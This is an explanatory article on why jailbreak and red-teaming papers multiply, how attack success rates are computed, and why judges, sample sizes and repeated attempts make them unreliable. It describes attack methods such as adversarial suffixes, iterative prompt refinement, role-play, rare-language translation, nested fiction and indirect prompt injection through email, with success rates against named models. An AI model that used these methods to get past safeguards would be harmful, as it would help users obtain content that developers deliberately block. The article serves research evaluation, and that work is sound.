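# Why so many incremental jailbreak and red-teaming papers are written, and what they contribute

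## What a jailbreak paper is and what makes one incremental

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, give help or content that its developers trained it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Academic researchers began publishing them in 2023, and have since published so many that some of their colleagues have asked them to stop.

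A jailbreak paper is an attack paper, meaning its main contribution is a way to make a model or its safeguards fail. A defense paper contributes a way to prevent, detect or withstand attacks. The complaint is about incremental attack papers, which exploit a known weakness somewhat better but reveal no new one. These attacks target a model's trained habit of refusing.

### How models learn to refuse

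Models learn to refuse requests late in training. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and the model learns some things they would rather it did not pass on. Two further stages then shape its behavior, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a small set of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare its outputs and training rewards the kind they preferred. These stages change what the model does with hazardous knowledge but do not reliably remove it. Even changing the behavior is difficult, because developers struggle to specify what they want precisely enough for a model to do it across the whole range of real uses, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International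 AI Safety Report 2025*.

An example from OpenAI in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how small a jailbreak result can be. The company's o3 model received the same technical question about igniting pyrotechnics in two wordings. It refused the one that hinted at bad intent and answered the other in full, with figures. It had been trained to judge requests by their apparent intent, so it answered a request with no visible intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI based safety training on the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward however useful it is, while a refusal that offers a safe alternative can still get a substantial one. In a controlled comparison, this improved safety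 on requests with both innocent and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious ones.

Developers no longer rely on a model's training alone. Many also screen its inputs and outputs with separate models called classifiers, and monitor its use after release. Bengio and colleagues call this layering defence-in-depth. An attacker may have to get past several safeguards, including the model's own refusals.

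### Jailbreaks and red-teaming

*RICoTA* (2025), a paper about users' attempts to test a chatbot, traces the term "jailbreak" to the practice of circumventing restrictions on private systems. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave it a working definition for language models in *Jailbroken*. The attacker starts with a prompt P that the model should refuse, submits a modified prompt P′ instead, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. If P asks about a bomb and the model explains how to make a bath bomb, it has neither refused nor complied, and they labeled such outcomes "unclear". They did not grade responses for accuracy or usefulness, because they were studying the refusal mechanism rather than the harm.

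Red-teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined it as organized testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often with the developer's cooperation. A red team may well use jailbreaks, but it aims for coverage, and one strong attack adds little to that. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, describes the aim as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), in which Anthropic released 38,961 attacks on its own models, aimed to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs of every sort the testers could find.

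Red-teaming can also start earlier than jailbreaking. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) divides red-teaming into three steps: explore what the model tends to produce, establish a way to recognize harmful output, and only then attack. The first two steps are needed because models often fail in ways that nobody defined in advance. A jailbreak paper can skip them by taking its harmful requests and its definition of success from an existing benchmark, which leaves the attack as the only new part. Jailbreaking for its own sake, then, is work whose product is the break itself, whether or not anyone uses it to repair the system or to learn something general about why it failed.

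The line between academic jailbreaking and red-teaming is hard to draw in practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on the scope or structure of red-teaming or on how to assess it, and a worry that some of it is more performance than risk reduction. Many academic attackers also act like red-teamers in how they disclose their results. Wei and colleagues, for example, informed OpenAI and Anthropic of their results and withheld the specific prompts for their strongest attacks.

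### What an attack paper reports

The main result in a jailbreak paper is nearly always an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack is judged to have worked. The judge is a person, a rule or another model that classifies each response as a success or a failure.

Judges differ in which responses they count as jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and responses, then compared six automatic judges with the experts' majority vote. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time. A simple rule-based judge agreed 80% of the time but counted 23% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. The team chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, which agreed only 76% of the time but misclassified just 7% of the harmless cases. An attack's success rate is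 therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what judged the responses.

It also means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST sorts attackers by their knowledge, from white-box (full access to the model's internals) to black-box (almost none), and by whether they can send queries, tamper with training data, plant text in documents the model will read, or alter the model itself. The attacker in Wei and colleagues' paper has only a chat window. Threat models used to be tighter in research on image classifiers, where the attacker could typically change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, whereas attackers of language models can usually type anything. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that attacks are hard to compare without such a bound.

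An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it is meant to beat. It is the proper test of a defense because a real attacker would study the defense too. Wei and colleagues use "adaptive" more loosely, for an attacker who chooses the next attempt based on the model's earlier replies.

### From image classifiers to chat models

Research on attacks of this kind predates chatbots by about a decade. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network mislabel it. They found one for every network and every sample they tried, and the changes were mostly too small to see. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labeled every altered image in one set an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including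 networks trained on entirely different data, so the fault could not lie in the quirks of a single model. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and used this explanation to develop a fast way to generate adversarial examples. They also trained a network on such examples and reduced its errors. Together, the two papers contain most of the elements of later work, including an attack, its transfer to other models, an explanation, and a partial defense that consists of training on the attack.

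*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When the team trained the question-writer to maximize offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The trained model repeatedly exploited one weakness, making this an early case of the success rate rising while the variety of failures fell.

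These aimed to find bad behavior of any kind rather than to defeat a trained refusal, so they were not jailbreaks in the strict sense. Jailbreaks arrived with ChatGPT. People wrote them by hand and shared them on social media. The best-known family was role-play, in which the model takes on a character free of rules. In July 2023, Wei and colleagues offered an explanation for why jailbreaks work. Some attacks exploit competing objectives, setting the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Others exploit mismatched generalization by putting a request into a form, such as an unusual encoding, that the model learned to understand in pre-training but never learned to refuse. Attacks built on these two principles succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested, including every prompt in a set from the developers' own red-teaming.

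The landmark paper of the same month was *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Automatic search had worked well against image classifiers but poorly against language models, because text is made of discrete units that a program can't adjust by small amounts as it can a pixel. GCG made it work reliably. It searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and a single string can work for many different requests. Against Vicuna, an open chat model, the attack produced harmful behavior on 99 of 100 test requests. Strings built only on open models also worked on commercial models whose internals the team could not see, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though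 only 2.1% on Claude. Attacks had transferred between models in 2013 too, but now the targets were products with a very large public. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison was still wondering on his blog whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack, and he thought the company's classifiers were relevant to the answer.

In October 2023 Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, which finds jailbreaks without access to a model's internals and with much less labor. An attacking model proposes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and the judge's verdict, and tries again. PAIR often needed fewer than twenty queries, while GCG used about 256,000, and its prompts were ordinary readable text. It succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, 48% against GPT-4, and none against Claude 2. A successful attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents. Perez and colleagues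 had already used one language model to attack another. PAIR added a target trained to refuse and a search that learns from each failed attempt.

### A new vulnerability or a better attack

Javier Rando, who co-wrote the position paper on adversarial machine learning, thinks the literature since then has mostly added attacks on known vulnerabilities. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post on the 2025 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, he asks researchers to decide before they begin whether they are looking for a new vulnerability that helps others understand how the security of language models fails, or "just looking for a better attack that exploits an existing vulnerability". He considers the second of little academic interest.

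Suppose that method X hides harmful requests inside a fictional story, and that a paper reports success against model Y on 60 of 100 requests. A second paper presents X′, which uses another kind of story and succeeds on 65. The gain may be real, and someone who needs the strongest available test of Y might want X′. But readers of the first paper already knew that Y's refusals weaken inside fiction, and they learn nothing more from the second about why. Y's developers still have the same problem to fix. Rando's post describes the typical jailbreak paper in nearly these terms, including the five-point gain.

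Now suppose that Y becomes an assistant that reads its user's email, and a third paper studies an attacker who never talks to Y. The attacker sends the user a message with hidden instructions, and Y follows them in 15 cases out of 100. That is far lower than 65, but the paper contributes more because the threat model has changed. The attacker is now a stranger and the victim is the user, so training Y to refuse harmful requests from its user does not address the problem. NIST calls this kind of attack indirect prompt injection and already has a section on it, so such a paper would no longer introduce a new threat model today.

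Real papers are seldom so easy to sort, and GCG is the best example. Zou and colleagues wrote that all its elements already existed in very similar forms, and that it differs from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, by a "seemingly minor change": it considers replacements at every position in the string rather than just one. A reviewer with only that description might fairly have called the paper incremental. But when the two methods were tested on making Vicuna produce exact harmful strings, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%, and Rando himself counts GCG among the fundamentally new approaches. A large enough improvement can change what people believe is possible. Nobody has defined how large that improvement must be, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues concede that the field has no clear standard for what counts as a novel attack.

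Researchers have not settled when two attacks exploit the same vulnerability. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) examined a model's internal activity under different types of jailbreak and found that a pattern extracted from one type could be used to weaken attacks of other types. This may mean that jailbreaks that look different work through similar mechanisms. If so, some families that seem new are closer to variants of existing ones. Other experiments have found mechanisms specific to each family, which would suggest that the families exploit different vulnerabilities.

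"Incremental" is therefore a judgment about what a paper contributes, and authors and reviewers can disagree on it in good faith. Rando accepts that people are poor judges of their own work's impact and wants reviewers to help judge it. But reviewers can judge only from the paper. Whoever developed X′ may suspect that it works for a different reason than X does, and unless the paper tests that with an experiment, reviewers can only compare the two scores, 60 and 65.

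## How many attack papers there are

No one has published a clean count of jailbreak papers. The closest available figures come from two 2026 counts of AI safety papers at large conferences, sorted by topic, and several looser tallies of preprints. By the conference counts, between a fifth and a quarter of published safety research involves attacking models or hardening them against attack. The number of these papers has risen steeply since 2023, as has the number of papers on nearly every other language model topic.

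### Safety papers at ten conferences

The larger count comes from *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities. Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025, from four conferences in machine learning, three in natural language processing and three in ethics. They classed 2,182 as AI safety, which they defined as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

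Some of this increase comes from the growth of the conferences. The ten together accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. The largest, NeurIPS, received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 24.52% of them. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes that rate as on par with earlier years, so the conference seems to have grown because researchers submitted more papers, not because it accepted a larger share. If safety papers had kept their 2020 share of the ten conferences, their number would have risen from 34 to about 99. The other 1,180 or so reflect a shift toward the subject.

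The biggest topic was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with 761 papers. Red-teaming came second with 422, or 19.3%, and adversarial robustness, or how well models withstand hostile inputs, had 127. Four topics closer to misalignment and catastrophe had 28 papers between them: control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned), scheming and deception, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. That figure bears on whether the field's talent is well allocated, but it is also the one most affected by what conference counts leave out.

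### How the sorting worked

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify papers because keywords can have several meanings. "Alignment", for example, can mean lining up two images. In the first stage, a cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They told the model to choose safety or ethics when unsure, because the second stage could remove papers kept by mistake but could not recover lost ones. This left 3,172 candidates for safety.

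In the second stage, another version of the same model reread the candidates with much longer instructions that included worked examples of borderline cases. It rated how central safety was to each paper, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the primary goal. Removing the papers rated 1 left 2,182. In the same pass, the model also assigned each paper a main topic and recorded its methods.

To check the labels, the pair had Gemma 4, a model from a different family, repeat both stages on samples of 400 and 454 papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper should survive the second stage, but κ was only 0.46, the lowest for any label that the main counts depend on. About three-quarters of the candidates survive,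 so two models that mostly answer yes will often agree by chance. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided answers, was 0.79. One of the authors also read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed in the second stage and agreed with the original label on 29.

The total of 2,182 could therefore be off by a few hundred, but errors of this kind can't explain a rise from 34 to 1,282. The looser first-stage count rose along with the final one and was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above it every year. The topic labels are also fairly reliable, with 85% agreement and a κ of 0.83 across seven broad groups of topics. But red-teaming and adversarial robustness are in the same group, so these figures don't measure how well the labels separate the two.

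### A second count

A public tracker of safety papers that went online in 2026 covers only three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), but over a longer period than Silva and Oduro, from 2019 to 2026, with NeurIPS 2026 still to come. It lists 2,328 safety papers out of 55,794, or 4.2%. Its yearly shares are close to Silva and Oduro's: 1.5% in both for 2023, 4.2% against their 4.0% for 2024, and 6.1% against their 6.4% for 2025. For the two conferences already held in 2026, the share was 8.3%.

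| Main topic | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Tracker, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Scalable oversight | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities, biorisk | 28 (1.3%) | 101 (4.3%) |
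| All other topics | 209 (9.6%) | 166 (7.1%) |

The two counts differ sharply on red-teaming and on adversarial robustness, but the two topics together make up 25.2% of safety papers in one count and 25.1% in the other. The two classifiers probably divided the topics differently, since a paper that attacks a model and then trains it to resist could reasonably go under either. The combined share is more reliable than 19.3% or 12.3%, although it includes defenses.

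The two counts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both used DeepSeek models to classify papers from their titles and abstracts, with nearly the same four classes and list of topics. The tracker's three conferences also supplied 59% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's collection. Any error in the shared definitions would skew both counts in the same direction.

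### From red-teaming papers to attack papers

A red-teaming paper may offer a benchmark or a way to organize human testers instead of an attack. Silva and Oduro also recorded the methods in each paper, and found that 21.4% of safety papers, or about 470 over six years, design an attack. This is probably the best available figure for attacks at these conferences, but it can include papers that aren't mainly about attacks, because one paper can have several methods. For example, a defense paper that builds an adaptive attack to test its own defense would count. The figure also leaves out most of the older literature on fooling image classifiers, because Silva and Oduro filed robustness work on narrow image models under reliability.

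They write that the field moved from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. The three groups of papers behind that remark grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, but they cover much more than attacks. Over the whole period, 422 of their 1,206 papers are on red-teaming, while 522 are on alignment training, which teaches models to behave well, or on safeguards such as filters. The groups also include the 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk, the sort of work that attack papers are supposed to be crowding out. The 2020 figure is based on only 34 safety papers, about six of which were in these groups.

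### What the conference counts leave out

Both counts cover only main conference tracks, so they omit workshops, preprints and company reports. They also omit the security conferences, where attack papers outnumber defense papers, according to *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026).

Including the security conferences would not have added much to the count, at least for the early years. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) collected all 72 papers centered on language models from four leading security conferences and four software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 38 concerned the security or safety of the models themselves, while the others used models for tasks such as finding bugs in software. Silva and Oduro counted 740 safety papers in the same two years. The security conferences may well publish more of this work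 now. NDSS, one of the four, accepted 265 papers for 2026, including some on jailbreaks, but a list of titles from one conference can't establish a trend.

Preprints are the bigger gap. A keyword search of arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers, found 351 safety papers for 2021 and 3,813 for 2025, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a blog post on the field's history. The 2025 figure is about three times what Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences that year. The post notes that broad search phrases bring in unrelated papers, and that each widening of the search looks like growth in the field. Its author produced these yearly counts with one combined search that counts each paper only once, and considers them the most reliable publication figures in the post.

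Two collections focus specifically on attacks, and one is more than three times the size of the other. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) uses 932 arXiv papers dated from early 2023 to mid-2026. They come from a database of language-model vulnerabilities maintained by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. The database covers attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection and red-teaming, along with some work on safety alignment, and has no published inclusion criteria. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt security last updated in May 2026, uses 272 papers that its authors selected, including work on defenses, benchmarks and datasets. Neither total can be used as the size of the literature. They also can't be added to the conference counts, because many preprints later appear at conferences and would be counted twice.

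Security papers about language models have multiplied mainly because research on the models' limitations has grown as a whole. The best evidence on preprints is *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of that research. It used a language model to pick out 12,261 arXiv papers that discuss such limitations in depth, and grouped them by topic in two ways. One method put 15.9% of them, about 1,950 papers, under security risks, a category that covers jailbreaks, adversarial prompts and backdoors. Under the other method, which allows a paper several topics, the share on security rose from about 9% in 2022 to 11% by the end of the period. The rise is statistically significant but small, and there was no significant rise among papers from the main language-processing conferences.

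Counts of accepted papers also miss much of the research on control and scheming, which often appears as a blog post or a report from a company or small research organization and may never be submitted to a conference. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* includes among its milestones Anthropic's sabotage evaluations and Apollo Research's tests of scheming, both from late 2024, and a 2025 study of control by Redwood Research. The conference figures therefore understate both attack research and misalignment research, and no one has measured which they understate more. The ratio of 422 red-teaming papers to 28 describes what these ten conferences accept, and the ratio for the field as a whole could be quite different.

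Even the number of safety papers depends heavily on how "safety" is defined. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a broader definition that includes robustness and explanation, and found 2,874 papers purely on safety among 102,329 conference papers. When Silva and Oduro matched papers across the two studies, they found that they had classified only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. They had put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, counts much more broadly. It reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. A percentage for attack papers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which total it is based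 on.

### What nobody has measured

None of these sources measures how many attack papers are incremental or how many have early-career authors, so claims about either rest on informed opinion.

The view that many attack papers are incremental comes from people who know the literature well. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project to turn published attacks into runnable code, notes that new jailbreaks are often "lightweight prompt or program variants". This carries some weight because the team had to work out what was specific to each attack to rebuild it. But the paper mentions it only in passing and gives no number.

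PaperNotes' *LLM Safety*, a page on a site that summarizes research papers, describes an experiment that comes closest to measuring how many attack papers are incremental. Researchers extracted about 17,000 adversarial "skills" from 32 attack papers, compressed them into roughly 400 basic ones, and found that they could reconstruct attacks outside that set from a small number of the old skills. This supports the view that new attacks mostly recombine known tricks. It doesn't show how many papers are incremental, because a new combination can still expose a weakness nobody knew about, and 32 papers is a small part of the literature.

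Asking a language model to rate novelty does not solve the problem yet. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database of nearly 4,000 papers that Claude scored for novelty, but it advises readers not to rely much on the scores. Its author, a newcomer, believes that most of the papers are not substantive and that academics write them mainly to build careers, but this is an impression of safety research in general, not a finding about attack papers.

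There is even less evidence on who writes the papers. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers, 78% appear on only one. Some of those are surely students, but the group would also include a senior cryptographer who tried one jailbreak project, and it would exclude a doctoral student with three papers. The tracker searched the full text of about 2,300 papers, on every topic and not just attacks, for links to safety organizations. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, was the most common lead organization, with 48 papers, or about 2%. The tracker describes these figures as a lower bound, since the search missed some affiliations and acknowledgments. Still, it linked only 150 of 954 papers from 2026 to any safety organization or funder on its list, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. These figures suggest that most of the growth came from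 researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations.

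## How an attack result is produced and scored

Researchers outside the safety organizations can write attack papers because almost everything they need is public. In a typical project, researchers take a published list of harmful requests, choose a few target models, run a new attack alongside some older ones, have a judge grade the responses, and report the share of requests on which each attack succeeded. Most of these steps require few resources, but the choices made at each step can change the reported success rate by more than the paper's claimed improvement.

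### From a list of requests to a percentage

The requests usually come from a public benchmark. The common benchmarks hold only 100 to 500 requests each, and many papers use just part of one, sometimes as few as 40 requests (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, 2025). One popular benchmark is AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG. Many later papers use a 50-request version without the near-duplicates.

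The targets are often small open-weight models such as Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download, plus one or two commercial models. An open model has no per-query fee and stays the same from one experiment to the next. It also gives access to the gradients that attacks like GCG need.

Researchers seldom have to build an attack from nothing. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared 34 published attacks in a survey for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and sorted them into seven types. Three types accounted for 23 of the 34: attacks that follow a model's internal signals, attacks in which another model writes the prompts, and attacks that use persuasion or framing designed by people. The code for 28 of the 34 is public, so a newcomer can take a working attack and change one component.

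The last step is the score. Suppose there are n requests and the attacker may collect up to K responses to each. The attack success rate is then

ASR = (number of requests with at least one response that the judge accepts) / n.

Results are scored per request rather than per attempt. An attack that fails 49 times and succeeds on the fiftieth counts as a full success if K, the number of attempts allowed per request, is 50, and most likely as a failure if K is 1.

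### What toolkits and new models save

Shared toolkits supply most of these parts. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit from Beyer's group, includes twelve attacks, benchmark datasets and thirteen judges, and loads open models from the public library Hugging Face. *Jailbreak Foundry* uses AI agents to turn a published paper into working code, which took an average of 28 minutes per attack. Once the attacks ran on its common framework, only 17.5% of the code behind the average attack was specific to that attack, and the rest was shared. This suggests how small the new part of an attack paper can be, although it measures code rather than research effort.

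Researchers use the toolkits less than one might expect. *AdversariaLLM* notes that most new attacks are still written in purpose-built code. It attributes this to toolkits that are inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and to an academic community that gives little credit for maintaining them. Attacks like PAIR, in which a model drafts the prompts, are relatively cheap to run, but a search like GCG's is a real burden for a university group.

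Each new model is also a new target. Xu and colleagues warn that an attack may stop working on the next version of the same model, so published results go out of date. *Jailbreak Foundry* ran 30 attacks against ten models, using the same requests and the same judge throughout. Every attack succeeded on at least half of the requests against the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The average success rate against the newer GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, and six attacks failed completely, but one still reached 94%. Half of the attacks failed completely against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded 82% of the time.

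Someone who reruns known attacks on a new model can therefore expect some to have stopped working and at least one to still work. Nobody will have reported those results before, so a model release can supply material for a paper without anyone having a new idea. This incentive is an inference from the pattern of results, and no study has measured how many attack papers were written because a new model came out.

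### Small gains on small samples

Suppose an older attack succeeds on 80 of 100 requests and a new one on 85 of another 100. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.054,

or about 5.4 percentage points. The gain is smaller than its own standard error, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.5 to +15.5 points. Each attack would need about 440 requests before a five-point gain reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

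Most papers run both attacks on the same requests, which can make the comparison more precise. The uncertainty then depends on the number of requests where only one attack succeeds. If the new attack succeeds wherever the old one did and on five more requests, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. If it gains fifteen requests and loses ten, the standard error is 5.0 points. A reader can't tell which of these happened from the two percentages alone. Even the first result could be due to chance. If two equally good attacks had different results on five requests, there would be a one in sixteen chance that the same attack succeeded on all five.

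Beyer and colleagues give a similar example, in which 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from 41.7% to 58.3%. They add that papers rarely report such intervals. They calculate that even key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, a well-funded lab, would have been inconclusive on the public datasets alone.

They also make the case for small datasets, which let researchers test ideas quickly and are sufficient when the effect is large. Showing that GCG was far better than AutoPrompt did not require 440 requests. The objection to small datasets applies mainly to gains of a few points, which are what incremental attack papers usually report.

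Software details can affect an attack's measured success rate as much as sampling does. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose, varying the template that formats the conversation, the model's numerical precision, and the filter that removes strings no user could type. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% without the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

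Bugs in the code have a similar effect. *AdversariaLLM* corrected errors in how earlier code split text into the units a model reads, and GCG's success rate rose by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack, requests and model weights. A team that compares its new method with a faulty version of an old one may therefore report progress that comes from the bug. This can happen without any dishonesty, because such errors often can't be seen in the published paper.

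### Judges that disagree

Early papers, including Zou and colleagues', counted a response as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a response can lack those phrases and still be unhelpful because it rambles, changes the subject or repeats the question.

StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) was an influential attempt to exclude these empty jailbreaks. A language model first checks whether the response is a refusal, and a refusal scores zero. Otherwise, the model rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is (s + c − 2) / 8, which ranges from 0 to 1. A vague answer that technically complies gets a low score.

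The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking of attacks, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). They ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each and scored the responses three ways: by checking for refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with the model Qwen3 following StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives the average success rate over the three models.

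| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
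| Examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation came first under two methods and last under the third. When the team read the final responses from one model, 31 of the 50 had simply translated the request back into English. The judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier counted no successes for nested fiction, while Qwen3 accepted more than a third. The team did not validate Qwen3 as a judge against human labels, so the last column can't be treated as ground truth either. A paper on translation could call its attack the strongest of the eight under either of the first two methods, and a paper on persuasion could do so under the third.

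Comparisons with human labels show which judges make fewer mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of responses that people had graded. The first set had 400 responses, and the best judge on it was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time and counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT matched the labels 89.5% of the time.

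The second set was harder because its 330 responses included no outright refusals. The judge from JailbreakBench, a popular benchmark, still agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%, so about 30 of the roughly 85 responses it counted as successes were failures. JADES came first again, though it may have had an advantage on the first set, which its own developers had assembled.

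Even an accurate judge can distort a comparison if it makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues set out the arithmetic in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. The expected score for one response per request is

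TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In one example, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On model A, the judge marks 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On model B, it marks 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%, and the 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge.

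Differences of this size occur in practice. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges grade the same 5.27 million responses, and the resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. They concede that language may be too ambiguous for any judge to be perfect, and that judges are steadily improving. But better judges don't correct the scores in older papers, which later researchers may still copy as baselines.

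### More attempts, more successes

An attacker who is allowed more attempts will succeed more often, even with the same attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392.

The second figure comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, while GCG succeeded on 31%. Both percentages may be right, but they measure different things, because Huang and colleagues' method had 392 responses per request to choose from and GCG had one.

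Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a baseline with no jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 160 unchanged requests from an earlier benchmark and collected 50 responses to each, with the output randomness turned up. They counted a request as a success if any response passed, which gave a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate.

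Part of the 83% also comes from requests that were not clearly harmful. One of the benchmark's "harmful" questions asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten requests about political activities, the team found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A model that answers such questions has not necessarily failed, so those answers should not count toward an attack's success.

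Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 responses to each of 50 unchanged requests. The success rate was 100% when scored by refusal phrases, 50% when scored by Qwen3, and 42% in one author's informal reading. So the danger from repetition is partly real, because a persistent user can also ask 100 times, and partly the result of errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failures, independently each time, it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one of 50 failed attempts.

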